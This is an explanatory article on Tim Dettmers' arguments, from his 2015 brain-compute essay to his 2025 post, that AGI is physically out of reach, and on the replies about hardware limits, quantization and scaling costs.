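# Tim Dettmers' case against near-term AGI and how it has been received

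## The 2015 essay on the brain and the limits of computing

Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist who works on making large AI models run on less hardware. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does research for the Allen Institute for AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. He created bitsandbytes, a popular software library that shrinks models to fit on cheaper machines. In 2023 he and colleagues introduced QLoRA, a method for adapting a language model after compressing its stored numbers to 4 bits each. His December 2025 blog post, "Why AGI Will Not Happen", argues from the physical limits of computing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is out of reach. He had held a version of that view for ten years and first set it out in a long essay about the brain.

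### Some terms

A GPU is the type of processor on which developers train and run most large AI models. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Arithmetic at 4 bits uses fewer computing resources than arithmetic at 16 bits but is less exact. Memory movement is the transfer of data between memory and the circuits that compute on it, which takes time and energy. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's performance improves predictably, but with diminishing returns, as developers add computation and data.

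Dettmers uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do everything humans can, including physical work, while many others mean only cognitive work. Machines could therefore take over every desk job without meeting his definition, and much of the later disagreement comes from this difference in definition.

### A neuron as a convolutional network

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, published in July 2015, Dettmers disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would match the brain's power around 2020 and its intelligence around 2030. Kurzweil expected a technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people remake the world, to follow soon afterwards. He had extrapolated the growth of computing power and compared it with an estimate of the brain's. Dettmers thought that estimate was far too low because it counted only how often neurons fire and how many connections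 they have.

Dettmers makes his own count by following a signal through the neuron. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the firing neuron releases chemical messengers that cross a small gap and bind to receptors on the next. The strength of the synapse depends on how much messenger arrives and how many receptors are available. Dettmers treats the product of the two as a weight, the number by which an artificial neuron multiplies an input. Charge then flows into the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron collects its inputs, and spreads and lingers there until the cell pumps it out. A convolutional network, the standard image-recognition system of the time, slides small filters over an image and sums the values under them. The mathematics of spreading charge is much the same, so Dettmers models the dendrites as filters that extend over space (the branches) and time.

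Dettmers also finds counterparts for the remaining steps. Charge in a dendrite sometimes builds up until it discharges as a "dendritic spike", which raises neighboring branches toward the same level. He compares this to max-pooling in a convolutional network, which keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood. The cell body fires only above a threshold, much as many artificial neurons output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative. Even above the threshold it sometimes doesn't fire, which he likens to dropout, which switches off units at random during training. On this account, one biological neuron takes about as much computing as a whole convolutional network.

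Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, laid out the multiplication that follows from this model term by term:

| Factor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 86 billion | neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | firings, or updates, per second |
| 10,000 × 5 | synapses per neuron, each over five time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | branches per dendrite, dendrites per neuron, and again five time steps |

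The product is 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers calls this a lower bound because it leaves out protein signaling, gene regulation, the brain's non-neuronal glial cells and whatever the brain does to learn.

The inputs are less precise than the three decimals suggest. About 50 billion of the 86 billion neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Dettmers gives these cells about 15 inputs and four dendrites each, yet the calculation uses 10,000 inputs and 50 dendrites for every neuron. His list of reference numbers puts the whole brain at about 10 trillion synapses, but 86 billion neurons with 10,000 each would have 860 trillion. The five time steps come from dividing the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognize an object into video frames at 30 per second, while the factor of 200 implies steps of 5 milliseconds. None of these errors is decisive alone, and a few shift the result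 in opposite directions, but a bound should hold up when its inputs are checked.

### From the brain to the end of the century

To turn the estimate into a date, Dettmers needed a starting speed and a rate of growth. For the speed, he used HPCG, a newer benchmark that tests how well a machine moves data around, as real applications do. He rejected the usual supercomputer ranking because it is based on LINPACK, a benchmark of dense matrix arithmetic that requires little communication between processors. The Chinese Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG. Reaching 10^21 from there takes 21 doublings.

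Dettmers gives three dates. "Moore's Law" yields 2037, although that implies a doubling roughly every year, faster than most people take the law to mean. The average pace of the previous 60 years, one doubling per 1.8 years, yields 2053. A doubling every three years yields 2078, the date he favors because the bandwidth of network connections doubles at that rate. Machines training a neural network together must constantly exchange parameters, so if their connections are slow, adding machines beyond some number slows the whole system. Memory had also fallen behind, and moving data to the circuits already took longer than computing on it.

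Dettmers also saw obstacles in energy use, manufacturing costs and physics. The Tianhe-2 supercomputer drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. A chip factory cost $9 billion, and the price was rising 7 to 10% a year. He expected quantum tunneling, in which electrons pass through barriers meant to hold them, to cause problems for chipmakers from 2016 or 2017. He also expected transistors to shrink to a handful of atoms around 2025.

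All three dates fall within this century, so Dettmers relies on two further claims to reach "no singularity this century". He argues that HPCG still overstates how well machines run deep learning, and that the brain needs more than 10^21. Together, these claims push his predicted date to 2100 or later. In a reply to a reader below the essay, he said AGI would take at least 100 years.

The argument also depends on the premise that no program could match the brain with much less computation. Dettmers argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection must have made them do as much processing as possible per calorie, and that engineers who do not yet understand how the brain learns have little ground for expecting to do better. He adds that nobody can disprove the claim that "our algorithms will be better." He grants some force to the comparison with aircraft, which outfly birds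 without copying feathers, and asks which biological details matter and which do not.

### What critics made of the number

In 2015, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, objected to the factor of 200 because neurons fire less than once a second on average. If the factor represents the firing rate, as it does where Dettmers introduces it, correcting it would bring the total below about 5 × 10^18. Byrnes reads the factor more charitably, as the time resolution of a simulation, and does not dispute it.

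Another reader, commenting under the essay, assessed the figure using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, the brain's roughly 20 watts could power at most about 10^22 operations per second, and probably far fewer, since no real system runs at the limit. Dettmers' lower bound is only one order of magnitude below this theoretical maximum, and he believed that the processes he had left out would add several more. The comparison is loose because a floating-point operation and a bit erasure are different units, but it still suggests that the estimate is very high for a lower bound.

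Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives the most detailed reply. He argues that multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, although most synapses are not on the same branch or even the same dendrite. The calculation for a distant branch needs only the combined effect of what happens elsewhere, so Dettmers should add the computation for synapses and branches instead of multiplying it. The two factors of five also add needless computation, because a program can update a running state for each neuron without revisiting every pairing of past moments. Most synapses at any instant have been inactive for hundreds of milliseconds, which saves another factor of about ten. Byrnes's total is about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat it as his own estimate of the brain's computation, because he is only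 criticizing Dettmers's number.

Byrnes's deeper objection would apply even if the arithmetic were sound. Simulating the brain's biology is a different task from running an equally capable algorithm. Biological oscillators are neural circuits so tangled that they have baffled neuroscientists for generations, while a programmer can write an oscillator in one line with a sine function. A full model of a transistor is also enormously complicated, but almost none of that complexity contributes to the computation. The compute needed to simulate a brain is therefore not a lower bound on the compute needed for AGI. Byrnes calls this part of his case a matter of intuition, and it leaves open the possibility that some of the messy biology is essential. But the burden of proof is on Dettmers, because his argument depends on a minimum compute requirement. His evolutionary argument does not establish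 one either. As a commenter under Byrnes's post observed, selection optimized the brain to run on 20 watts and pass through a birth canal, and a data center has neither constraint.

In December 2025 Byrnes added a note to the post saying that he no longer endorses many details of its opening section, on how much computation brain-like algorithms need, but is more confident than ever in the critique of the 10^21 figure.

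He defers to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, citing Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, including modeling the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from the parts that artificial systems can already imitate. He finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. He also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy.

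### The 2020 forecast

In a 2020 LessWrong thread where participants drew probability curves for the arrival of human-level AI, Dettmers wrote that his opinion had not changed in five years. He also went further than the essay, claiming that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He reasoned that nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He expected computing to reach all these limits "within a couple of years". He considered about two orders of magnitude of additional capability realistic and called anything beyond that "wishful thinking".

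He thought connecting more chips would help little because networks scale badly, and he reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubles training time. Better-designed models might yield another factor of 10 to 100. He saw quantum computers as the only way past these limits, so his probability curve peaked between 2035 and 2037 and then dropped to zero, until a friend advised him to move the remaining probability to "after 2100". One participant responded to the point about light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to hop between neurons, and light covers 1,500 kilometers in that time, so a computer nearly the size of the moon could still keep pace with a brain. The speed of light is therefore not an absolute barrier, though the practical problem with networks remains.

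*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* combined 14 forecasts and reported a median of June 2047. It attributed Dettmers' unusual curve to his definition, under which an AGI must not make any "silly" mistakes that a competent human would avoid. Dettmers said that if the system only had to solve problems better than humans on average, and could blunder now and then, he would roughly agree with the researcher Ethan Perez, who gave a 25% chance to AGI from scaling and combining existing techniques, most likely around 2029. This is a large concession from somebody who called AGI physically impossible, and it shows that much of that claim depended on his definition.

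### How many GPUs make 10^21 FLOP/s?

If the 2015 figure of 10^21 FLOP/s were right, reaching it in 2020 would have taken ten million of Nvidia's V100, Carlsmith's reference chip. Each V100 ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, so the chips alone would have cost $100 billion. Nvidia's B200, a data-center GPU that came into wide use in 2025, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 9 × 10^15 at 4-bit. Reaching 10^21 would take roughly 440,000 B200s at 16 bits or 110,000 at 4 bits.

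Companies now build clusters on that scale. In 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had about 200,000 GPUs, most of them from the generation before the B200, with 16-bit peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s each. Together they reach about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a fifth of Dettmers' figure for the brain, and clusters have grown since. By peak FLOP/s, clusters came close to the threshold about half a century before 2078, the date Dettmers gave for reaching it. From the V100 to the B200, the peak per chip rose about twentyfold at 16 bits, or about ninetyfold counting the move to 4 bits. The larger figure is nearly the two orders of magnitude he had allowed in 2020, and growth did not halt early as he expected. He never specified whether "capability" meant chips, clusters or models, so the forecast is hard to score more exactly.

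However, a chip reaches its peak speed only when its arithmetic units never wait for data, and they often do. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. To sustain 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, it must use each number it fetches more than 500 times. Multiplying large matrices allows that much reuse, but Byrnes thinks a brain simulation would be closer to updating a synapse once and moving on, which would leave most of the chip idle. The 4-bit figure also applies only if the calculation tolerates such coarse numbers, and nobody knows whether a simulated neuron would.

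Splitting the work across many GPUs adds another delay because they must pause to exchange results, which is why Dettmers preferred HPCG to LINPACK. If a cluster sustained a third of its peak performance, the estimate would rise from 440,000 B200s to 1.3 million.

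## The argument of "Why AGI Will Not Happen", December 2025

On December 10, 2025, Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, this time arguing mainly from computer hardware. He says he wrote the post because of a Twitter thread, conversations with friends and a growing sense that the thinking about AGI was "fundamentally flawed". In the thread, he had suggested that Gemini, Google's family of AI models, might signal a plateau in AI progress, and many people replied that scaling clearly still worked. He agrees that it works and that Gemini is a good model, but thinks further gains will soon cost too much.

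He blames the flawed thinking on an "echo chamber" in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ideas from Oxford philosophers, effective altruists and the rationalist community reinforce one another. He thinks these groups treat intelligence as an abstraction and forget that "computation is physical". An idea's origin is not evidence against it, so his case depends on his argument about hardware.

### The cost of moving data

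Dettmers argues that to produce new information from old, a processor must bring data from distant places to one spot and compute on it there. Smaller transistors make computing more efficient but help much less with moving data. His example is the cache, the memory built into a processor chip to keep data near the arithmetic circuits. The L1, L2 and L3 caches use the same technology, but L2 and L3 are slower than L1 because they are larger and farther away, so signals take longer to travel. He concludes that engineers could easily build a chip with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, about a thousand times the 4-bit peak of a B200, but no memory could deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. He again stressed memory movement and the "von Neumann bottleneck", the delay that comes from keeping memory and arithmetic apart, when he restated his case on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

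He also claims that the time and energy needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, which is too strong. The delay along a bare wire does grow that way, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. But chip designers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length, and the energy is roughly proportional to length too. The area within reach does grow with the square of the distance, and so the amount of memory that fits there does too.

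*Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides from January 2026 by the computer architect John Hennessy, puts the energy of one access at 10 picojoules for L1 cache, 20 for L2, 100 for L3 and 1,300 to 2,600 for memory on a separate chip. These figures allow a rough check of whether energy grows with the square of distance. An L3 cache often holds about a thousand times as much data as an L1 cache, so it is about 30 times as wide. If energy grew with the square of distance, an L3 access would take roughly a thousand times as much energy as an L1 access, but it takes ten times as much.

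Dettmers' argument needs only the weaker claim that moving data takes a lot of energy and time, which is sound. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules, less than a thousandth of the energy needed to access off-chip memory once. Arithmetic has also sped up more than memory. Hennessy lists a 50-fold rise in peak speed but only a 12-fold rise in memory bandwidth from the second to the seventh generation of Google's TPU, a chip built for AI. However, Dettmers exaggerates when he writes that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. On the second-generation TPU, from 2017, memory took up 44% of the area and arithmetic 39%.

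Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. One part of a transformer processes the information at each position in a text, and another part, called attention, gathers information from other positions. He sees these as the simplest ways to compute locally and to collect distant data, so he judges the design "close to physically optimal", though he offers no calculation. The best defense of this claim is that transformers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which use each number many times after fetching it. But this only concerns how well a model uses the chip. The physics of wires and caches does not rule out a different design that learns the same skills with a tenth of the operations.

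### GPUs and the limits of low precision

Dettmers dates the peak of GPU performance per dollar to around 2018. Since then, he argues, chipmakers have relied on features that they can add only once:

- 16-bit arithmetic
- Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor
- the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that copies blocks of data while the arithmetic circuits do other work
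- 8-bit arithmetic, and then 4-bit

The chronology is imprecise, since Nvidia was selling data-center GPUs with the first three features by 2017. A more charitable reading is that computation on the basic circuits stopped getting much cheaper, and gains from the new features obscured this for a few years.

Numerical precision is an example of a source of gains that can run out. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles the arithmetic that fits on a chip and halves the data to move. Chipmakers have already done this twice, going from 16 bits to 4, and can do it only twice more, down to a single bit. Citing his own research, Dettmers thinks even these two steps would bring no clear gain.

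Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of memory for a language model. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at 8 bits each uses as much memory as one with 60 billion at 4 bits. To find out which kind of model is more accurate, they ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters of trained models to as few as 3 bits and tested the models on four sets of word-prediction and common-sense problems.

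For a fixed total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, because the saved memory made room for more parameters. The trend reversed at 3 bits, where the largest models in two of the families scored about 35%, close to random guessing. Only one model did slightly better at 3 bits than at 4. Rounding parameters in small blocks, each with its own scale, also improved accuracy, because an unusually large number then distorts only its own block. Blocks of 64 add a quarter of a bit per parameter and improve accuracy almost as much as a whole extra bit.

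In the 2025 post, Dettmers writes that hardware makers have already adopted these findings and that any further change will trade off memory use against computing speed. The paper supports a narrower conclusion. It covers models rounded after training, which leaves open how well a model trained for 2-bit numbers from the start would work. The experiments also kept the inputs at 16 bits, and the link between fewer bits and faster answers holds for small batches of requests. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer note that a service with thousands of requests per second would need different scaling laws, and the post is largely about such services.

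They also called precision below 4 bits a major promising direction. In one of their comparisons, a method that uses sample data to choose the rounding made fewer prediction errors at 2 bits than simple rounding did at 3. The argument that a limit is approaching still holds, because even if 2-bit models worked well, chipmakers would gain one more doubling and have only one left after that.

After that, Dettmers expects only better HBM, cheaper chip packaging, and rack-level optimization, or improving how GPUs connect and share data. A major task in that optimization is moving the key-value cache, the stored results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing all of it. He thinks there is essentially one best design for such systems and that the big labs have no lasting advantage in building them.

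Others see similar obstacles. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) estimated that in roughly three years data movement could begin to limit training runs beyond about 10^28 operations, though much larger batches of training data might avoid this. Hennessy writes that the "easy gains" from specialized chips are "largely harvested". He calls for new algorithms, models and chip designs, and tentatively puts AGI 5 to 10 years away, by which he seems to mean broad reasoning at the level of human experts.

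Other hardware could still improve if GPUs stalled. A commenter on Dettmers' post asked about memristors, analog components that can store a number and compute with it in the same place. If they worked at scale, they would avoid much of the data movement at the center of his argument, but he does not discuss them. Existing chips may also have room for improvement, as Dan Fu argues in a reply that Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes.

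### "Linear progress needs exponential resources"

The second principle in Dettmers' post is that each equal step forward takes several times as many resources as the one before. He argues that physical resources take up space and get in each other's way, which makes it harder to bring more of them together, and that ideas in a mature field overlap, so most new ones only refine old ones. He points to physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled out theories. A leading theorist told him that current theoretical work in the field is either incremental refinement or "made-up problems".

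In AI, scaling laws describe the same pattern. Suppose each equal gain takes ten times the computation of the last, and the current model cost $100 million to train. If price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar buys) doubles every two years, it grows tenfold in about 6.6 years. A developer who waited that long could buy the next gain for $100 million too. If price-performance stops improving, each gain costs ten times as much as the last.

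| Gains | Computation needed | Wait on a fixed $100 million budget, with doubling every two years | Budget if price-performance stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 6.6 years | $1 billion |
| 2 | 100 times | 13.3 years | $10 billion |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 19.9 years | $100 billion |

Dettmers thinks AI has just moved from the first situation to the second. He writes that improvements in GPUs used to offset the rising demand for computation, so roughly linear spending bought linear progress. This account does not fit the history well. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, or tenfold about every year and a half. If hardware performance doubled every two years, it would have improved only 1.7-fold in that time. Developers also used more GPUs and trained for longer, so their costs were rising exponentially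 well before 2025.

This weakens his contrast between past and present, but it makes the worry about money more serious. Companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets at that rate, since the next step after $100 billion would be $1 trillion. The example also assumes that software stays the same, but a training method that needed a tenth of the computation would help as much as a tenfold increase in budget.

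### Forecasts and advice

Dettmers attaches dates to several of his claims:

| Claim | Date |
|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar peaked | Around 2018 |
| The last generation of significant GPU improvements arrived | By December 2025 |
| Rack-level and data-center-level gains run out | 2026 or 2027 |
| Further scaling becomes physically infeasible | "Maybe one, maybe two more years", so about the end of 2026 or 2027 |
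| AGI arrives | Never |

Dettmers thinks building data centers is reasonable for now because more people are using AI, but he warns that the hardware could become "a liability and not an asset" if research and software improve models more than scaling does. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. Companies could also switch to other hardware, such as Huawei's chips.

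He sees another threat in better software for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A large model is cheap to run only when it is spread over many GPUs and has enough users to keep them busy, so small operators pay more for each answer. With better software, he argues, they could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs, and the big labs' advantage "might vanish overnight". This is a stronger argument about the labs' profits than about the value of data centers, because cheaper AI could attract more use and the models would still need GPUs.

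Dettmers advises aiming for economic diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary work and products. He describes American companies as betting that whoever builds the best model will win the whole market, while China subsidizes applications and settles for models that are good enough. He gives no figures on adoption or productivity for either country. The advice could still be right, and it doesn't depend on AGI being impossible.

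### Robots and self-improvement

Dettmers objects that people in the Bay Area leave physical work out of their definitions of AGI. He includes it but argues that general-purpose robots will have little impact. Specialized machines already run some factories without people. Many of the unsolved tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating in most settings. He would rather spend two minutes unloading the dishwasher himself. Robot learning also follows scaling laws similar to those of language models, but physical-world data is much more expensive to collect.

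Dettmers' best point is about data, because a robot can't learn from trillions of words that people have already written. But this is still a claim about cost, and a task that isn't worth automating may be possible to automate. Whether it is worth automating depends on wages and the price of robots. Dettmers also says that physical work makes up the largest sector of the economy, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the remaining tasks have little economic value. The reader who asked about memristors suggested care for elderly people and dementia patients, which is important work that hasn't been automated.

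Dettmers rejects superintelligence for a related reason. Its proponents expect an AI as capable as its makers to improve itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gains in each round to make further improvements. Dettmers replies that self-improvement takes resources, and that each round will require more than the last. He thinks a superintelligence could fill gaps in what AI can do but would find little left to improve in GPUs, transformers or the software that runs them.

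The growing amount of research needed for each improvement doesn't by itself settle whether AI self-improvement would run away. If each improvement takes ten times as much research as the last, the next one comes sooner if the improved AI does research twenty times as fast, but later if it works only five times as fast. Dettmers doesn't estimate this ratio. His better argument is that thinking can't speed up some steps much. Engineers must still manufacture and test each new kind of memory, and a superintelligence would have to wait for the results. This suggests slower progress, and perhaps no runaway, but an AI could far exceed humans without improving forever.

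### Does "never" follow?

If Dettmers is right about GPUs and exponential costs, progress will slow and developers will eventually stop paying for more of it. But AI might reach human ability before they stop, because neither premise establishes how much computation that requires. If it takes only ten times as much as today, developers could get there even as progress stalls.

He comes closest to identifying a ceiling when he compares computers with the brain. He argues that animals can have only as many neurons as their food will support, and that humans got past the usual primate limit by cooking. If human brains were any larger, a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for both her brain and her baby's. He therefore calls human intelligence a "physical boundary" and says digital computation is close to the same kind of limit. But the boundary he describes comes from digestion.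 A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, and its owners can build another one. The comparison is a useful reminder that every computer has an energy budget, but it doesn't show that the budget is too small for AGI.

The brain is also evidence against "never", since it is a physical system that achieves human intelligence on about 20 watts. Dettmers answered this in 2020 comments on LessWrong, where he wrote that silicon packed as densely as a brain would overheat, and that factories could not make it reliably even if engineers solved the cooling. He also argued that growing a brain from proteins would require measurements that our instruments are too large to make. These are serious obstacles to copying the brain's density and efficiency, but an AI that takes up a warehouse would not need to match either.

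In the conclusion of the 2025 post, Dettmers qualifies the title somewhat, writing that AGI "as commonly conceived" will not happen. But by his own account the common conception leaves out physical work, so his arguments about robots don't apply to it. His case against AGI in the cognitive sense rests on his arguments about hardware and rising costs. These give good reason to doubt that scaling alone can continue at its recent pace for many years, but much less reason to conclude that AGI will never happen.

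### What changed after 2015

Dettmers predicts a hardware stall in both texts. In 2015 he expected stacked memory to ease the data bottleneck for a while and saw nothing ready to follow it, much as he now expects little beyond better HBM and packaging. He also made the argument about cooking and calories in the earlier essay, but used it there to show how efficient the brain must be. In 2025 he uses it to argue that intelligence has a ceiling.

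His conclusion is stronger than in the earlier essay, which gave dates for when a computer would match the brain. The post gives none because he no longer expects hardware to improve enough to matter. It also leaves out quantum computers, which in 2020 he considered the only possible route to AGI.

The largest omission is Dettmers' estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. The estimate was weak, but it was his only figure for how much computing AGI would take. Without it, he cannot show that AI will fall short of human ability after the one or two years of scaling he still expects.

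## Replies to the post and Dettmers' follow-ups, December 2025 to January 2026

Within about a week of the post, Dan Fu replied with an essay, "Yes, AGI Can Happen", arguing that developers are far from using the full capacity of the hardware they already have. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and vice president of kernels at Together AI, a company that sells computing power. A kernel is a program that runs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Together AI benefits if customers believe better software can get much more out of existing chips, but anyone can check Fu's main figures against public data.

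### How much computing power goes unused

Fu argues that developers waste most of the computing power they pay for. According to Together AI's summary, training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilization (the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a job achieves). Utilization is often in the single digits when a finished model answers users. Fu expects further gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls current models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet fully used clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. He adds that models already do valuable work, such as writing fast GPU kernels with an engineer's guidance.

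The 20% figure is about right. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 37 billion parameters for each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 in total. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of GPU time on Nvidia's H800, or 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU. That is 17% of the chip's peak at 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, but 35% of its peak at 16 bits. Utilization looks low partly because reducing precision raises peak speed more than actual speed. Moving to 4 bits could have the same effect.

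If each gain again takes ten times the computation of the last, tripling utilization from 20% to 60% gives about half a gain. One can estimate what newer clusters add by starting from the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta was training on 32,000 H100 GPUs in early 2025. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100.

| Improvement | More computation | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization rises from 20% to 60% | 3 times | 0.5 |
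| Training moves from 8 bits to 4 | 2 times | 0.3 |
| 100,000 B200s replace 32,000 H100s | 7 times | 0.9 |
| All three | 43 times | 1.6 |

At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, the factor of 43 from Fu's figures would last about two and a half years. Counting from early 2025, it would run out in the second half of 2027, about when Dettmers expects further scaling to become infeasible. Still larger clusters would extend the period, but Dettmers expects their cost to become too high.

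Dettmers could also answer that idle chips support his point about memory movement. To produce the next token for a group of users, a GPU reads each parameter from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. With 16 users, that is 32 operations per parameter, but a B200 needs more than 500 to run at full speed with 16-bit numbers, so its utilization cannot exceed about 6%, however good the kernels are. Serving more users at once raises utilization, but each user's key-value cache also takes up memory.

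Software can get around some of this. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass, so the large model does more work with each parameter it reads. Fu and Dettmers discussed this method on The MAD Podcast, along with "mega-kernels", which combine many operations in one program to reduce pauses and data movement.

Dettmers (2026) gives another reason for doubt in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, where he says he left efficiency research in August 2024 partly because it was "hitting diminishing returns". He knows the field well, but he specialized in reducing precision, where few steps remain, and Fu wants to close a larger gap.

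Fu's point about older hardware also weakens the AGI post's evidence from the scaling improvements of 2025, which the post calls "not impressive". If developers trained that year's models mostly on earlier chips, those improvements would be weak evidence of what the new clusters could do.

### What a dollar buys

*AI progress, after 2025* (2025), from Air Street Press, an AI investment firm's publication, considers both essays and concludes that the constraints are real but have redirected progress without stopping it. Its main evidence is that the model capability a dollar buys doubled, by its measures, every three to four months for Google's flagship models and every six to eight months for OpenAI's. Even at the slower pace, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, compared with 6.6 years if it comes only from hardware that improves twofold every two years.

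This is a serious challenge to an argument based on hardware prices, because users pay for answers and software can make answers cheaper. But the figures are better evidence that existing abilities are spreading than that models will keep gaining new ones, because prices can fall without any advance in the best models. A company might accept lower profits, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

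Air Street Press also cites Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads the initial training of Google's Gemini 3, and reports that hundreds of people contributed thousands of small improvements to the model. Dettmers had suggested that Gemini might signal a plateau. Borgeaud's experience suggests there was still much to improve, although it also fits Dettmers' principle that each step forward takes more resources than the last.

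### The joint podcast

On January 22, 2026, Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays with the investor Matt Turck on The MAD Podcast. They disagreed about how much performance is left to gain from existing hardware but agreed that AI's impact comes from usefulness and diffusion, which makes it less important whether a system counts as "AGI".

Both also recommended using agents, AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss". He compared managing agents to managing interns, who need clear context and manageable tasks.

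Agents that write better kernels can speed up the chips they run on, which is a modest case of AI helping to improve itself. The gain is limited because utilization cannot exceed 100%, so better kernels could make training at most five times as fast as it is at 20% utilization.

The episode ended with predictions for 2026, including more kinds of chips, small specialized models and designs beyond the standard transformer. One such design is the state-space model, which can move less data because it keeps a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Some real systems already used it. In the AGI post, Dettmers had cited similar models as an example of research too close to the transformer to yield more than "very minimal gains".

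### Public reactions

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, discussed the AGI post in *AI 146 Chipping In* because Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had drawn attention to it. Mowshowitz objects to including robotics in the definition of AGI, though he expects people to solve robotics within a few decades at most, even without self-improving AI. He also rejects the post's description of 2025 and argues that one weak year would not establish a permanent limit. He likens the post's conclusion to closing the patent office because nothing is left to invent.

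Mowshowitz says little about memory or chip prices, so his reply is stronger against the claim that AGI will never happen than against the prediction of a slowdown. He also reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI saw some good points in the post but found it far too absolute.

Programmers raised similar objections on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One commenter wrote that GPU progress had slowed but not stopped, and that GPUs probably aren't the most efficient hardware for AI. Another observed that a person lying in a hospital bed still has general intelligence, which is a good counterexample to a definition that requires physical work. A reader who generally agreed with the post still thought "never" was too strong.

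One commenter cited a 1997 estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that do similar visual processing, then multiplied the result by about 100,000 to account for the brain's larger size. The commenter converted the total to roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one high-end graphics card. That is within Carlsmith's range and one ten-millionth of Dettmers' 2015 figure. If the estimate is roughly right, the main thing missing for AGI is software.

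The post also had defenders. One argued that Dettmers was describing where current hardware and methods lead, and that his argument did not cover a completely new kind of computer. That position is more plausible than the one in the title, but Dettmers does write that AGI "will never happen". Another reader liked his point about automated factories and compared general-purpose robots to a car that can cross any terrain, which few people need once there are roads. Some users flagged the thread as unsuitable for the site, and others asked why.

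In a comment on Dettmers' site, Jeff Brower drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's efficiency. He wrote that the brain uses 40 watts (about twice the usual estimate) and sends signals at only meters per second, while the best AI systems need megawatts. He concluded that the brain must work very differently, perhaps through a vast memory that it searches by content, and he expects AGI to happen. Nobody has shown how to build such a memory, but the comparison suggests that current AI systems are far from the best possible design. Memristors, which another reader mentioned, would be one way to explore alternatives.

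### An opposing estimate of the limits

Nine months before the post, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimated that AI could improve by many orders of magnitude in "effective compute", a measure that treats better software as equivalent to more hardware. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note.

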